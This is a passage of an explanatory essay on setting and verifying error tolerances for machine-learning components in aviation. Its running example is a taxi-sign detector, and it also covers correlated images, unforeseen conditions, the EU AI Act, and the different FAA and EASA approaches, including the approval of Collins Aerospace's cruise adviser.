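He sets *ε*, the largest acceptable error in the measured rate, to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. He sets *δ*, the accepted probability of a larger error, to 0.001. The formula then requires 26,393 independent samples. If the detector misses 10% of them, the developers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%. Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would need only about 6,800 samples here.

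This is enough to turn a degree of robustness into a decision. The authority can ask for the measured miss rate, compare it with 0.1, and approve or refuse. Any engineer who disagrees with the limit can see which step to dispute.

### When bad weather doubles the miss rate

Pai assumes clean images, so the calculations below, which are not his, use his formula with other miss rates. They still assume that misses are independent.

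| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1/400 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1/4 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | Equal |
| 0.15 | 6.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 3.4 times |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 20 times |
| 0.30 | 3.9 × 10<sup>−2</sup> | 190 times |

Suppose that rain doubles the network's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The network still finds the sign in 80% of images, and many robustness tests would count this as a moderate loss. But the component now misses the sign about 78 times as often, at 20 times its target rate. The component fails only after the network misses the sign at least seven times, so its probability of failure grows with roughly the seventh power of the network's miss rate. A tolerance chosen by looking only at the model's accuracy could therefore easily allow a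 loss that is unacceptable for the component.

Whether the rain also breaches the requirement depends on how often it rains, since the target is an average over taxi operations. If rain affects 2% of approaches, the average probability of missing a sign is 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, which is within the target. The average reaches the target when rain affects about 3.9% of approaches. At 10%, it is 4.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, more than twice the target. The average miss rate per image is then 0.11, below the limit of 0.124, so meeting that limit doesn't guarantee meeting the target.

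A designer could compensate by confirming a sign after four detections instead of six. The component would then miss only 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> of signs even in the rain, but it would give more false alerts. If the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images that have none, the probability of a false confirmation in 12 such images rises from about 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 2.2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 periods of 1.2 seconds, so the crew would get roughly one false alert per taxi. Pai leaves false detections out of his derivation and concedes that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

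### Twelve images of nearly the same scene

The formula treats the 12 images as separate chances to find the sign. But the camera takes them within about 1.2 seconds, from nearly the same position and in the same light. If a low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

In the extreme case, the network finds the sign in either all 12 images or none. The component then misses the sign with probability 0.1, which is 500 times the target, and the post-processing does not help. In a milder, more realistic case, the network might miss the sign in half the images on the 1% of approaches that face a low sun, and in slightly under 10% on the rest, keeping its average miss rate at exactly 0.1. The component would then miss about 39% of the signs in low sun, and its overall probability of missing a sign would be 3.9 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, as high as if the network's miss rate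 had doubled on every approach.

Assuming independence also makes strict targets look easy to meet. Under the formula, the network could meet a target a thousand times stricter by reducing its miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.044. An authority should be suspicious of such a result, because it comes almost entirely from assuming that an error on one image does not change the chance of an error on the next.

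Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so the model's assumption of independence does not hold. He argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and constant failure, so requirements derived from them describe the tolerable worst case. The low-sun example shows why this argument is not enough to justify the per-image limit, since a network can meet that limit while its errors cluster and push the component far over its target. But Pai uses the formula only to write the requirements. To verify them, developers must test both the network and the whole component with realistic, correlated images. This seems right, and it makes the component's target of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> more important than the per-image limit of 0.1.

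It also greatly increases the amount of test data needed. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would supply 26,400 images, but if images from the same approach are nearly identical, each approach counts as little more than one independent sample. The developers would then need about 26,400 approaches, which means recordings from about 13,200 flights at two signs per flight. To test the component's target directly with 99.9% confidence, they would need about 34,500 independent approaches without a missed sign. For the target a thousand times stricter, they would need 34.5 million.

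### Who sets the tolerance

The probability allowed for a minor failure comes from published aviation guidance, but the analyst chooses the confirmation threshold, the margin and the confidence level. Pai adapted his example from an earlier safety assessment of the same system, which confirmed a sign after five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. By his formula, that combination would miss 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of signs, twice the target. He considers the earlier justification weak. Two groups of specialists thus set limits that differ by almost a factor of two for nearly the same detector.

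An authority has little to check such limits against. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant, and Pai points out that its guidance neither explains how to derive them from a safety objective nor gives a range of admissible values. A single number would not suit every system, because a miss rate that is acceptable in a backup for attentive pilots would be far too high for an aircraft that taxis by itself. However, the applicant proposes the limit and benefits if it is lenient.

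The EU AI Act gives even less guidance. Article 15 sets no metrics or thresholds, and Tamponi and colleagues fear that providers will therefore choose their own arbitrarily and comply only superficially. According to a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the technical standards that should fill this gap need to be few and general, yet prescriptive enough to apply in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. They prefer the wording of the Commission's formal request, under which standards should include specifications for particular uses where relevant and at least offer providers a range of technical options.

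They argue that the right assessment depends on the use, the data and the type of model, and illustrate this with two networks that detect disease in medical images. One finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams reported changes in the same accuracy measure, but a good result in one test is almost no evidence that a network would do well in the other.

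Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose layers of standards. A general standard would define terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances, their causes and possible remedies. A public repository would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods and report their experience between official updates.

This would help providers choose what to test, and a shared list would make an obvious omission harder to defend. Providers would still need another way to decide how much loss to accept. Other providers' experience shows what current products achieve, which may be worse than what safety requires. Pai can derive a number because aviation already links the severity of a failure to an acceptable probability. No comparable table exists for systems that grade students or screen job applicants, so the standards for those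 domains would first require agreement on how much harm is tolerable.

### Situations of unknown frequency

Every probability in the derivation assumes that the developers know what the component will meet in service. For conditions on their list, they don't need to know how common each one is if the component meets its accuracy target in every one. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, so that training cannot sacrifice rare scenarios to improve common ones. If the sign detector misses at most 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of signs in each of clear weather, rain and low sun, its average miss rate over these conditions stays within that limit however often each occurs. This requires a large test set for every scenario.

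The method does not work for a situation that is missing from the list. Suppose the developers accept the average after all, and the known conditions, including rain on 2% of approaches, use up 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of the allowance, leaving about 0.7 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. If the component misses every sign in an unforeseen situation, such situations may occur on no more than about 1 in 14,000 approaches. To support that limit with 95% confidence, the developers would need a random sample of about 41,000 recorded approaches, none of which involved a situation missing from the list.

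If the developers find new situations, they can estimate how often more will appear. A standard method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is to divide the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once in the records by the number of records. If 20,000 approaches contain six such kinds, the probability that the next approach presents a new kind is about 6/20,000 = 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, roughly four times the remaining allowance. The estimate depends on how finely the developers sort situations. It also assumes that future approaches resemble past ones, which would be false if, for example, an airport installed flickering sign lamps next year.

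A monitor for unfamiliar inputs does not remove the problem, even if engineers test it on situations they withheld from training. The National Academies warn that the error rate from such a test applies to future unfamiliar situations only if the withheld ones are representative of them, and that nobody can check this before the system enters service.

The authority could instead rely on a reasoned argument without numbers, as conventional software certification largely does with its emphasis on a careful process. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a learned system can meet every objective of the existing standards if its criticality is low and its developers accept certain assumptions about their workflow. This approach avoids probabilities that nobody can measure. But a careful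 process does not determine how many missed signs are acceptable, and an argument without numbers is hard to refute because a developer could always claim, for example, to have considered bad weather thoroughly.

A numerical target has the opposite weakness, since a precise figure can rest on a poor list of conditions. It is sensible to require numbers for the listed conditions and an argument for the list, which can include evidence. For example, the National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently and compare them. If two teams produce nearly the same list, the authority has some reason to believe that it is complete, although both may have overlooked the same thing. The remaining uncertainty cannot be reliably quantified, so the authority has to limit the harm instead, for instance by approving the detector only as a backup.

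### What the FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace

The FAA started with a function for which most of these difficulties are small, Collins Aerospace's level D network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Collins worked directly with the FAA for more than a year.

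Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence in the company's submission:

- the network's design, its intended use and its ODD
- the origin and preparation of the training data, with the training procedure, tools and parameter choices
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function

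The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which the agency uses to settle new questions in a single project. The network had to meet the full requirements of its assurance level even though it was only one part of the software. The agreement covers only what counts as evidence of compliance and is not a general finding that neural networks are safe. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report the accuracy the FAA accepted or any separate limit for robustness.

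For a network with few inputs, a developer can sometimes prove a limit on the error instead of relying on a probability. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a Collins method that divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each region. Where the proof fails, the method obtains more data and divides the region further. If every proof succeeds, the error is below the threshold for every input in the space, so the developer does not need to know how often each condition occurs. Clavière demonstrated the method on an avionics function that the presentation's summary does not name, so the demonstration is not evidence that the FAA relied on such a proof for the cruise adviser.

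The proof applies only inside the ODD, the region that the developers chose. Liu, who also works for Collins, explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that a failure outside the ODD is irrelevant to certification, and that developers usually draw the ODD too broadly. They often take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination within those ranges. For a cruise adviser, this could include a fully loaded aircraft at an altitude that it can reach only when nearly empty. Liu proposes using the convex hull instead, the smallest region without dents that contains all the recorded points. This removes many impossible combinations and makes a proof easier. It could also exclude a rare, possible combination that nobody recorded, which the proof would then not cover.

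The cruise adviser is therefore a useful precedent for small networks with measurable inputs and mild consequences of failure. It is a much weaker precedent for a camera-based detector, even at the same assurance level, because the detector has neither a few measurable inputs nor an older algorithm to check it against.

### How FAA and EASA practice differs

| | EASA | FAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of work | General guidance first, then approvals | Individual projects first, then general standards |
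| How it handles a new case | Special conditions and certification review items based on its concept papers | Issue papers agreed for each project |
| Early applications | No learned components at assurance level A or B | Low-criticality functions, such as advice at level D |
| Main emphasis | Control of the data and the learning process, with evidence of performance | Measured characteristics of the finished model |
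| Who proposes acceptable values | The applicant | The applicant |

EASA names robustness in its objectives. The FAA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, instead describes six characteristics of a model from which the applicant has to derive requirements. These include expected error, confidence, sensitivity, behaviour and completeness. Behaviour covers whatever the model does outside its ODD, which the FAA calls unintended behaviour. Completeness requires the data to cover all valid inputs.

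For the sign detector, the FAA's method would naturally lead reviewers to ask how often the finished component misses a sign on real approaches, a question that correlated images make especially important. EASA's emphasis on data would make reviewers less likely to overlook that nobody had collected images in the rain. An applicant who wants approval from both agencies may have to prepare both kinds of evidence, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make some applications uneconomic.

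They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which the two authorities can accept each other's findings. They also want the agencies to publish more detailed issue papers and review items for common uses. These documents would partly serve the purpose of the repository that Tamponi and colleagues propose, especially if they included the accepted error rates and the reasons for them. The next company with a sign detector could then start from a tolerance that an authority had already examined, and would have to explain any departure from it.
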